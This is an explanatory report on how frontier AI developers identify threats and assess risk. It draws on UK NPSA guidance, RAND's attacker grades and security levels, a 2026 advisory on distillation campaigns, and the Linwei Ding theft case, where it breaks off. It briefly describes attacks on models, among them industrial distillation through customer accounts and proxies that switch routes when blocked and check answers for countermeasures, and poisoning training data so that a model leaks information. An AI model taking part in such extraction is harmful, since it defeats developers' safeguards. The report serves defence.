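# Threat identification and risk assessment for AI developers: terrorism, hostile states and local threats

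## What is an AI developer asked to do before it chooses security measures?

Before an organisation buys security equipment or writes security rules, its managers identify threats and assess risks. They work out who might deliberately harm the organisation and what those people want, then judge how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do. Official British advice on this long centred on terrorist threats to critical national infrastructure. In October 2023 the government also proposed the practice to frontier AI organisations, its term for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

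The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) asks AI developers to identify the threats they face and then "assess risk using recognised processes". The threats may come from terrorists, hostile states or sources that are "more local and specific", and developers should draw on a range of internal and external resources to identify them. "Internal and external" here refers to where developers look for information, not where attackers are. The document covers staff who abuse their access in a separate set of recommendations. Identifying threats and assessing risk are two points in an eight-point list on protective security, which means physical, personnel and cyber security planned together. The list falls under security controls, which include protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model. Security controls are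 one of nine safety processes in the document, which was published just before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023.

The UK government at most asks AI developers to follow the document. It wrote that the document should not be read as policy that must be enacted, described it as a potential menu for a very small number of organisations, and left those organisations to decide which parts apply to them.

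The eight points condense Protective Security Risk Management, an older and more general method from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). NPSA is the part of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that advises organisations on physical and personnel security. It replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, founded in 2007, and has a wider remit because state theft of science and technology now reaches well beyond power stations and railways. A sister body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers computer networks. The government's list follows NPSA's *Protective Security Risk Management* step for step, sometimes word for word, and ends by referring readers to NPSA's website for more detail. Developers need that detail because the instruction "Assess risk using recognised processes" does not specify which quantities to estimate or whose tolerance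 for risk should settle the outcome.

### The terms, applied to one office

A hypothetical developer trains its models in a distant data centre but rents two floors of a city office block for its researchers. A server room on the upper floor holds a copy of its newest model's weights so that the researchers can run experiments on the model.

The copy is an asset, meaning something whose loss, theft or damage would hurt the developer or others. NPSA's *Asset Identification Guide* (2023) tells managers to ask what could cause reputational damage, financial damage, or injury and death if someone stole, damaged or disclosed it, and what could help a hostile party further its aims. The second question is important for weights because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. The researchers can carry on working, and the harm depends on what the thief does with the model.

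A threat actor is a person, group or state that may deliberately cause harm. In the office example, suppose it is a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights. NPSA defines the threat as the intent to inflict harm, and the threat vector as the means of carrying it out, here a cleaner the service has bribed. Other official definitions are broader. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, takes the key terms in its *Risk Management Guidance* (2024) from international standards. The guidance defines a threat as any potential cause of a security incident, without mentioning intent. NPSA's narrower definition suits this subject because people who intend harm choose their target and can change their plans.

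A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat actor could exploit. For example, a cleaner's pass opens the server room, and nobody has reviewed the list of passes for two years.

Likelihood is the chance of the event, and impact is the harm that would follow. "The intelligence service tries to recruit someone in the building this year" and "the intelligence service steals the weights this year" are different events, and the chance of an attempt may be many times the chance of a success. A likelihood estimate is therefore meaningless unless the assessor writes down which event it refers to and over what period. NPSA includes harm to third parties in impact, as well as harm to the organisation. If a copy of the model is stolen, the impact includes the developer's lost commercial lead and any harm the new holder does to other people with the model.

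A risk is a threat to an asset, judged by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. NPSA's glossary describes a risk as a situation that could arise from threat and vulnerability together, so a developer can reduce a risk without removing the threat. It cannot stop a foreign state from wanting the weights, but it can cancel the pass that opens the door, or delete the copy of the weights kept behind it so that an intruder would find much less to take.

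Risk appetite is how much risk the organisation's leaders are willing to accept, and ProtectUK's definition also covers the type of risk. This developer's leaders might tolerate the theft of a laptop or two each year, but not any arrangement that would let one bribed person steal the weights. After the developer has cancelled the pass and required two people to open the room, some risk remains, because two people can collude and a hacker doesn't need to enter the room. This is the residual risk, which someone senior has to accept or pay to reduce further.

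### The eight steps

The first step in NPSA's method is to identify assets and systems by listing everything the organisation needs in order to operate and everything of particular value to it: physical items, data in any format, people with scarce knowledge, and crowded places. NPSA recommends that a group drawn from across the organisation do this. A security manager, for example, may know about the server room but not know that a research team keeps a second copy of the weights on a test machine.

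Next the group ranks what it has found by categorising and classifying it. Categorising sorts assets by criticality, the harm that losing them would do to the business and to others. Classifying sorts information by sensitivity, the damage that would follow if the wrong person saw or misused it. The same object can rank very differently on the two scales.

Identifying threats yields a list of possible attackers and what each might want. The 2023 paper mentions only "internal and external resources" for this, but NPSA names them as the organisation's own knowledge, the intelligence agencies, NPSA and the NCSC, the police, other government agencies at home and overseas, partner organisations and peer groups. Some of the information from these sources is public. In October 2026, for example, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors",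 as reported in *'Expect to be spied on'* (Koopman, 2026). Such a warning is reason enough for a young AI company to put espionage on its list, but it doesn't help with the harder question of which of the company's assets a foreign service would target, or how.

The developer then assesses risk to put the list in order of priority. For each threat matched to an asset, it estimates the likelihood and impact. NPSA says the fundamental part of this step is the ability to understand how uncertain these judgements are and to prioritise in line with the risk appetite that senior decision-makers have expressed.

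The developer records the results in a protective security risk register, which lists each risk, its rating, its owner and the action being taken. The register can take any form, though NPSA advises making it detailed and compatible with the registers the organisation already keeps for financial or operational risks. Leaders use it to decide how much risk to accept and where to spend, and an auditor can later use it to see why they made those decisions.

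No one proposes a measure until the sixth step, setting a protective security strategy. Staff then take the highest-priority risk, check whether existing protection is adequate, and propose additional measures to a decision-maker only if it is not. In the office, they might find that the server room already has a good lock and that the only problem is who can open it.

During development and implementation, the organisation then turns the approved strategy into a prioritised list of measures, each linked to the technical guidance needed to carry it out. Before anybody specifies a product, the organisation writes a statement of need, which sets out what a measure has to achieve. The last stage of the cycle is review, which happens at regular intervals and also whenever the threat or operating environment changes, or someone needs to know whether a new measure works. An AI developer's environment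 changes every time it finishes training a stronger model, because the same server room then holds something more valuable.

Measures wait until the sixth step partly to avoid wasting money. NPSA warns that poorly defined requirements lead to solutions that miss the vulnerability, are over-engineered or are poor value. The UK government's *Manage risk and threats*, which advises ordinary businesses, shortens the method to three stages but keeps the same order. It says a business has to understand how it is at risk, and from whom, before it can develop measures. It adds that a business should accept that it cannot protect everything. The business therefore has to choose what to protect, and it needs the assessment to do so without guessing.

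Some security measures are worth having whoever the attacker is, and a developer that postpones them until its register is complete leaves itself exposed in the meantime. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of protection matched to five grades of attacker, and judge that developers can probably begin on the lower three today, "independent of an organization's specific threat model". Cancelling old passes, for example, costs almost nothing and needs no analysis. Identifying threats first becomes important for measures that are expensive or can change how a laboratory works, such as isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel, because a developer could easily adopt them against the wrong attacker.

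NPSA says the eight steps are a model of the wider process "rather than a specific format for risk assessment itself", and that each organisation probably has its own preferred way of calculating risk. Two developers could therefore both follow the guidance and rate the same threat differently. NPSA does fix the starting point, which is the organisation's assets. ProtectUK calls this an asset-based approach and says it suits organisations that want detailed decisions about particular assets. It contrasts this with an event-based approach, in which assessors spend less time on the inventory and work from possible attacks. Listing every asset takes time, and an AI developer has some that are hard to list.

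### What an AI developer has to protect

The UK government names these assets: models, data (including feedback from users), prompts, software, documentation, and assessments of models, including information about potentially unsafe capabilities and ways a model fails. NPSA's general guidance adds staff and buildings. Together, they give roughly the following inventory.

| Asset | Where it is | What an attack on it could do |
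|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Files on servers, which a developer can keep few and central | Give a thief a working model at once |
| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, conversations, researchers' memories | Help a rival to build better models for years |
| Training data | Storage systems, data suppliers | Expose private or commercial data; altered data can degrade a model |
| Records of dangerous capabilities | Test reports, evaluation prompts, internal messages | Show an attacker what the model can do and where its safeguards fail |
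| Staff | Offices, homes, conferences, travel | Injury or death; loss of scarce knowledge; pressure to hand over access |
| Offices | Often in shared city buildings | Injury; a way in to everything kept there |
| Computing sites | Data centres, the developer's own or rented | Halt training and service; open a route to the weights |

Stealing a model's weights has different consequences from stealing algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals weights can run that model immediately, without doing any research. An insight can't be run, but a thief with the computers, data and engineers to use it can apply it to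 one generation of models after another. The impact of stealing an insight therefore depends on who steals it. A training method that could transform a well-funded state laboratory's programme is of little direct use to a lone criminal, though the criminal could sell it.

Weights and insights also leak in different ways. A developer can keep weights on a handful of guarded servers, whereas an insight may be only a few lines of code or a couple of sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important insights could escape through an overheard phone call or talk at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights to a much higher standard than its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. They decline to say which insights deserve protection at all and leave that to the developer. The second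 step is meant to make developers reach this kind of judgement.

Records of dangerous capabilities are a more unusual asset, because a developer creates them through careful testing. Its testers try to find out whether a model will help with tasks such as attacking a computer network, and they write down which requests succeeded. More thorough testing therefore produces more records to protect. These records are useful even to an attacker who has no access to the model's weights.

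An inventory also has to cover assets outside the organisation. NPSA includes those that third parties maintain or operate, which for an AI developer can mean a rented data centre or a contractor that handles its data. It also includes items of little value, such as uniforms and identity documents, because a criminal can use them to reach other assets. NPSA warns that the value of assets changes. A research insight becomes less valuable once a rival publishes it, and a seemingly unimportant set of test results may become more valuable when the model they describe goes on sale.

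### Why classification changes the answer

The copy of the weights in the city office ranks low on criticality, because the developer could fetch another from its data centre if the server burned. It ranks at the top on sensitivity, because the damage could be enormous and permanent if a foreign intelligence service read it. The researchers who work there rank low on sensitivity, because nobody needs to keep their existence secret, but at the top on criticality, because their deaths would be the worst thing that could happen in the building. According to NPSA, the purpose of ranking assets in both ways is to help an organisation tell where it needs counter-espionage measures instead of, or as well as, counter-terrorism ones.

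The measures differ because the attackers have different aims. A spy usually wants to go unnoticed, so much of the defence is detection. Against state threats, NPSA recommends seals that show whether someone has opened a room or container, window treatments that stop people outside from seeing in, clear desks, zones that exclude mobile phones, escorts for visitors and physical separation of the most sensitive teams. A bomber does not need the attack to stay secret, and the corresponding measures in NPSA's *physical security* guidance are blast-resistant glazing, screening of vehicles and deliveries, and protected spaces inside a building where people can shelter. That guidance also asks designers to carry out a smaller-scale threat identification, deciding which weapons and delivery methods they need to address before they develop any requirement for blast protection.

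A developer that skipped the classification could spend heavily on measures that don't address the threats it faces. It might strengthen its windows when the threat is a bribed cleaner, or set up a phone-free zone when the threat is an attack with a van. NPSA describes secure rooms as mainly a defence against surreptitious attack, which may offer only some resistance to forced entry. Some measures help against both kinds of attacker. Access control does, and NPSA notes that the principles in its search and screening guidance, which it wrote for finding explosives and weapons, also apply to finding hidden recording devices.

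One UK government case study shows how security measures follow from the asset being protected. A foreign investor approached a small British communications company that made sensitive technology for government departments and private industry. The risk would have come from the share purchase, so fences and guards would not have reduced it. After a risk assessment, and before selling the stake, the company separated its most sensitive projects from the rest, made sure it could audit access to the information, limited that access to people who needed it and had passed the right checks, and made a board member responsible for the risks.

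### Attacks on the developer and harm done by its users

The 2023 instruction to identify threats is about attacks on the developer's weights, people or buildings. It falls under security controls, which the UK government lists separately from "Preventing and Monitoring Model Misuse". Misuse includes a terrorist asking a chatbot for help, which may be what an AI company first thinks of when it reads the word "terrorism". The attacker in such cases may be a paying customer using the access the developer sells, and the victims are usually strangers to both.

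Public statements often mix threats to AI companies with misuse of AI tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that McCallum, in the speech that warned start-ups about spies, also said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. The warning about spies concerns attacks on companies, but the remark about terrorists concerns what people do with AI tools, so it is not evidence of a bomb threat to a developer's own offices. McCallum's greatest worry, that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, is also about misuse, and Constantin notes that this has not happened yet.

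Attacks on the developer and misuse of its model can overlap. Theft of the weights is an attack on the developer, but it can lead to misuse that the developer cannot monitor, since the thief runs the model on other machines. A user can also attack the developer through distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of the developer's model, and can do this through ordinary customer accounts. In its security recommendations, the UK government advises developers to log what users send to their systems, because some attacks rely on repeated querying, and to consider how misuse of a model could affect wider society. NPSA's definition of impact includes third parties, so a developer can record both kinds of harm in one risk register. They need separate entries because they require different controls. Cancelling a cleaner's pass protects the weights in the server room but does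 not stop a customer with a valid password from misusing the model.

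## How can very different attackers be compared?

A developer's list of threats might include a lone vandal, a ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service. To decide which to prepare for, its staff have to describe them all in the same terms. Security analysts usually compare attackers by capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is the skill, people, money and equipment an attacker can use. Intent is what the attacker wants and how strongly. Opportunity is a chance to reach the target, such as a door that unlocks for passes it should reject.

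Intelligence analysts have long paired the first two. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, takes the standard statement of the idea from the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as a formula in 1958:

*Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

British and American agencies already thought about threats this way, though Vandepeer does not suggest that they put numbers into the formula. It multiplies capability by intent because, as the intelligence scholar Richard Betts put it, the threat is zero if either is zero. A friendly government with superb hackers is no threat to a developer, and neither is someone who hates the company but can do nothing about it.

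The third factor is opportunity. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, a Geneva demining centre's manual for teams that clear improvised bombs, combines capability, intent and opportunity in a "threat triad" for working out the most likely threat. A columnist in the trade publication SecurityWeek says opportunity is especially useful to defenders because they can influence it, while they generally have no control over an attacker's capability or intent. In the office example, the cleaner's pass is the foreign intelligence service's opportunity. An assessor who ignored opportunity would rate the service the same even after the developer cancelled the pass, and one who ignored intent would have to treat every skilled hacker as an enemy.

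The same attacker often rates differently on the three factors, so an organisation has to decide how to combine them. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, describes an older method from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The method grades attackers from 1 to 5 on capability (which includes opportunity), intent, and targeting, meaning how narrowly and persistently they pursue one victim. For example, an extremist group that wants to disrupt critical infrastructure picks a victim known for poor cyber security, so that it can use existing hacking tools and save its few new ones. The group scores 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. The organisation would prepare for a level 5 attacker if it used the highest score, or level 3 if it used the lowest. Bodeau and colleagues accept either rule, provided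 that the organisation applies the same one to every attacker.

Some organisations assume that a determined group will eventually acquire the skills to match its aims, while others expect it to keep doing what it has done before. An AI developer has some reason to take the first view, because defences against the strongest attackers may take years to build.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

*Categorizing threat*, a report by Duggan, Gaines and Veitch from the American government laboratory Sandia, argues that there are now too many known groups to study and build defences against each one, and that most detailed information about the more capable groups is classified. Generic grades of capability avoid both problems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides grades specifically for AI developers to use, called operational capacities and numbered OC1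 to OC5.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
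| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities |

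The grades apply to operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserves OC5 for a handful of operations. A skilled criminal group that sends the same malicious email to a million strangers counts as OC1, because it puts almost no effort into any one victim. A developer therefore has to judge how much effort an attacker would devote to it in particular, which depends partly on the attacker's intent.

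The budgets can also be misleading because they cover the specific operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that keeps a stock of such flaws can use the same one repeatedly, so each further attack costs it far less.

OC3 is the most mixed of RAND's grades, since it includes both a disgruntled senior researcher and a ten-person crime syndicate. The researcher is an insider, someone who causes harm through access they were legitimately given, and may have no hacking skill or money. RAND's reason for grouping the two is that a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

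### From 38 ways in to five levels of defence

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting out-of-date software and cracking passwords to bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' products and seizing a site by military force. Most have been used before. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of its successful use, if several experts reported secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

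The experts were 32 interviewees, including six government security specialists, fourteen staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They estimated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, commented on draft scores and argued over them at workshops. The final scores run from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of exact scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

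The table of scores in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* shows large differences between vectors. Two of them, converted into probabilities, are:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

An amateur with $1,000 has about an even chance of tricking someone at an ordinary technology company, and a crime syndicate will probably succeed. Resources beyond a syndicate's add little. By contrast, RAND's experts gave attackers in the three lowest grades little chance of succeeding with an armed break-in, which becomes likely to work only in the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

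Each percentage is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-defended developer should expect lower figures. Success means that the attack brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. If a theft needed three such steps and each had an independent 50 per cent chance, the whole theft would succeed about one time in eight. RAND's scores do not estimate how many attackers will try, and repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If five amateurs each had an independent 50 per cent chance of tricking somebody, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

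The experts agreed most about digital attacks, while their views varied widely on physical intrusion, human intelligence (getting information by influencing or deceiving people) and suppliers. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower grades, so the scores for state attackers are the least certain. RAND thinks these scores may well be too low, because government experts told it that most such attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also assumed that the state was foreign. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government used intelligence services against domestic companies.

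RAND matched the five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 should probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying only that someone could plausibly claim that an SL5 system would stop most OC5 operations.

RAND used the scores to help decide which measures belong at which level. A measure against a particular vector goes into the lowest level at which the matching attacker scores above 1. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, so basic staff training and multifactor authentication, which asks for more than a password, appear at SL1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so SL3 is the first level with a programme against insiders and a rule that several people must approve sensitive access to the weights. Armed break-in first scores above 1 at OC4, so SL4 calls for more guards than SL3.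 RAND also revised the levels with its experts, adding measures such as independent layers of defence in case one fails, with two layers at SL3 and four at SL4.

Under this design, a developer can fully meet SL2 without planning any defence against its own employees. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Fixed levels like these go against a trend in cyber security for general frameworks to let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND objects that organisations then reach very different ideas of what adequate security is. It considers this acceptable when a company is protecting only its own money, but not when a theft could harm the public. A shared scale gives outsiders a standard for checking a developer's judgement, though RAND acknowledges that it can also draw attention away from the developer's particular needs.

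The scores are also more than two years old. RAND noted that several of them, including those for social engineering and distillation, could change very quickly. In a later essay for IFP, an American think tank, contributors to the framework write that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If so, the number of people in an operation will be a poorer guide to what it can do, because one person directing AI agents may do work that took a team in 2024.

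### Extending the scale to algorithmic insights

The 2024 scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights. They kept the five grades of attacker and consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by correspondence. The experts first filled in worksheets, answering yes or no on whether each attack vector was feasible and each defence effective. The researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale and calculated "gap scores" comparing what an attacker can do with how well the proposed defences would work. A large gap suggested that a security level was too weak or unnecessarily strict. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

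The result was a list of 44 vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues carried 38 over from the earlier framework, some with large changes, and added six because people can communicate an insight in ways that they cannot communicate a file of weights:

- drawing secrets out of someone in apparently innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
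- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning an AI model's training data so that it later leaks information

The participants rated human-intelligence routes, and other risks from people and poor procedures, as highly feasible for every grade of attacker. In the 2024 scores, by contrast, bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate were all unlikely to succeed for OC1 and OC2. Much of the difference probably comes from what is being stolen. An amateur can hardly bribe someone to copy terabytes of weights from a guarded server, but might well hear a researcher explain a training method at a conference dinner. Employees can also leak an insight without any attacker persuading them.

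The finding is less precise than the 2024 scores because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report it in words, without a table of scores for each vector and grade. Only three of their 20 participants specialised in human-intelligence attacks. Still, if every grade of attacker can use a route, a developer does not need to work out which grade it faces before closing that route.

The new scale has five insight security levels, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. These levels supplement the security levels for model weights.

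| Level | Meant to stop | For weights | Added for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Multifactor authentication, basic training | Systems that detect intrusions |
| 2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | OC3 | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, insider programme | Formal compartments with codenames and access lists |
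| 4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, strict travel policies |
| 5 | OC5 | Purpose-built data centres with one-way data links | Isolated facilities, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

The one-way links come from a separate design for running models at SL5, described in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. In that design, the operators accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

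Compartments are the main difference between the two sets of defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader gives her a summary, which is all she needs. At level 3, she receives an edited summary through a logged channel, and the transfer triggers an alert because it is the first between the two compartments. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, and two people carry the answer between buildings on a removable drive.

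### Why protect weights at level 4 and insights at level 2?

A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it expects attackers to prefer the weights. Cost is another reason for this choice.

Level 4 protection for weights mainly affects a few computer systems. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a hardware limit on how fast data can leave storage makes theft slow and easier to notice. Few people need to read the complete file, and most can work through a restricted interface. Researchers would notice these measures, but they could still talk to one another. A limit on data transfer does not protect an insight that fits into two sentences. To protect insights at Level 4, the developer must control people. It restricts their foreign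 travel, reviews their publications, asks about their relationships and searches them as they leave secure areas. These controls may also slow the research that produces new insights. Some insights would not justify them, because rivals will discover the same things independently within weeks.

Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, but it cannot be relied on to stop an OC3 attacker. By choosing it, the developer accepts that a crime syndicate, a dissatisfied researcher or a state could probably take its insights. This residual risk belongs in the risk register, with the name of whoever accepted it. Level 2 would be a poor choice for a developer whose main advantage is a training method that a well-funded rival could use for years.

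### Where the scale fits badly

An arsonist with no technical skill could buy a can of petrol and set fire to a developer's office at night. Measured by people, time and budget, this is an OC1 operation at most. A developer that read the grade as a measure of danger would conclude that SL1 was enough, but SL1 measures such as passwords and staff training wouldn't stop a fire. Arson isn't among RAND's 38 vectors because it doesn't help anyone steal weights, and RAND explicitly left attacks on a model's availability outside its scope. The arsonist needs very little capability to kill someone, so the likelihood depends almost entirely on intent and opportunity.

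A criminal gang hired by a state is also hard to grade, because its capability depends on what the state provides. A gang that might be a typical OC3 attacker alone may stay at that level if the state only pays it a fee. If the state also supplies secret software flaws, intercepted communications and protection from arrest, the operation has the main features of OC4. Because RAND grades operations, the developer can assess what the gang and its sponsor can do together. It should record the sponsor's intent separately, because a gang that might otherwise move on to an easier victim may have orders to obtain one particular company's model.

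The grades fit rival companies least well. RAND puts industrial espionage in OC3, but a large rival could spend far more than $10 million and may employ better AI researchers than any intelligence agency. It lacks a state's legal cover and has to fear lawsuits, so it may never use most of that capacity. Unlike hackers, it can hire the developer's staff, buy access to its model as a customer, or meet its researchers at conferences, all without a break-in. It can also use a stolen insight immediately because it already has the computers and engineers. The developer would do better to list these routes than to argue about whether the rival is OC3 or OC4. RAND advises users to pick the grade that fits best and adjust their defences where the real attacker differs.

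A more basic limit is that RAND assesses terrorist groups only as potential thieves of model weights. It lists well-resourced terrorist organisations under OC3 and says that an SL3 system can likely thwart them. It also gives OC3 attackers at most a 20 per cent chance of success in an armed break-in, but that score combines their ability with their willingness to go ahead "when necessary to steal model weights". A terrorist group that wants to kill researchers has no interest in the weights, so the low score is not evidence that it would fail or that it would not try.

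According to MI5's *Threat Levels*, the officials who set Britain's national terrorism threat level consider the available intelligence, what terrorists are capable of, what they intend, including the kinds of target they might choose, and how soon they might attack. Opportunity is not on this list, presumably because the level covers a whole country, so a developer has to assess it for each of its own buildings. MI5 warns that specific, reliable information about a threat is rare and that intelligence is likely to be incomplete.

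Even with those questions, the result will be less certain than a grade from OC1 to OC5 might suggest. Vandepeer argues that the formula of capability and intent is too simple for non-state attackers. Analysts used it during the Cold War to assess clearly defined states and later applied it to groups that are often hard to define. A state's army is visible for years before it attacks, but two or three people with a vehicle may show almost no capability until the day they use it. The risk register therefore needs at least two entries for the city office. For theft of the weights, the developer can take a grade from RAND's scale and compare its defences with the matching security level. For an attack on the people inside, it has to judge who might want to hurt them and how easily that person could get in.

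## What do hostile states and insiders do to AI developers?

A state may act against an AI developer to copy what its models can do, learn its secrets, sabotage its work or gain an advantage in a war. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these aims than for others. Amazon has confirmed that drones hit its data centres during the 2026 Iran war. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, but claim only that the Chinese government probably knew. In the best-known theft case, a judge found that prosecutors had not proved a link to a state. The clearest case of tampering with a model involves a lone security researcher.

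The link to a state matters because "hostile state" covers people who act for a government, not everyone who lives under it. A developer that assumes every Chinese company or employee acts for the Chinese state will misjudge their aims and resources.

### Copying models through customer accounts

The most detailed official account of copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The NSA collects electronic intelligence, and CISA is the US government's civilian cyber-security agency. The three agencies accuse six companies of distillation, using the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They put the scale at billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) across millions of requests since at least late 2024.

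| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Took reasoning and specialist skills from 12 models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi-K3 and GPT-4o data for Kimi-K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve coding, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve reasoning and coding in M2 |
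| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, among other models |

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests at the same time through the American developers' own programming interfaces, through cloud providers and through aggregators, which sell access to many models and automatically obscure who the user is. A grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" got around the American companies' ban on users in certain countries. The Chinese companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another.

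The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one customer could explain. They also want model developers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare what they see, because each may see only a small part of a campaign. When a developer suspects distillation, they recommend subtly altering the answers to make the copied data less useful. This may work less well than the agencies hope, because they report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures. A developer that suspects the wrong account would also give worse answers to an honest customer.

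The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. But DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a few billion tokens would be well under one per cent of that. The claim may still be right, because a small amount of well-chosen reasoning data can improve a model far more than its volume suggests. The agencies' dates are harder to explain. They say DeepSeek had copied 12 models by mid-2025, but the 12 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

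The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is consistent with the government ignoring, encouraging or ordering the activity. The benefits that the agencies describe, faster model development and lower training costs, are commercial. This is evidence that rivals copied a product, probably with their government's knowledge, but it does not establish that the government directed them.

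Whether a company is acting alone or for a state hardly matters for defending customer accounts, because the same monitoring applies either way. It matters more for the rest of the risk register, because a company acting alone will probably keep to requests, subscriptions and recruitment, whereas a state that wanted the same model could also use bribery, intercepted communications and the other resources of an OC4 or OC5 operation.

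The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Her denial did not address the particular models or methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations before the agencies did.

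### Theft of secrets: the case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card that helps them communicate. They contained no model weights, but they would help someone build the machines used to train a model.

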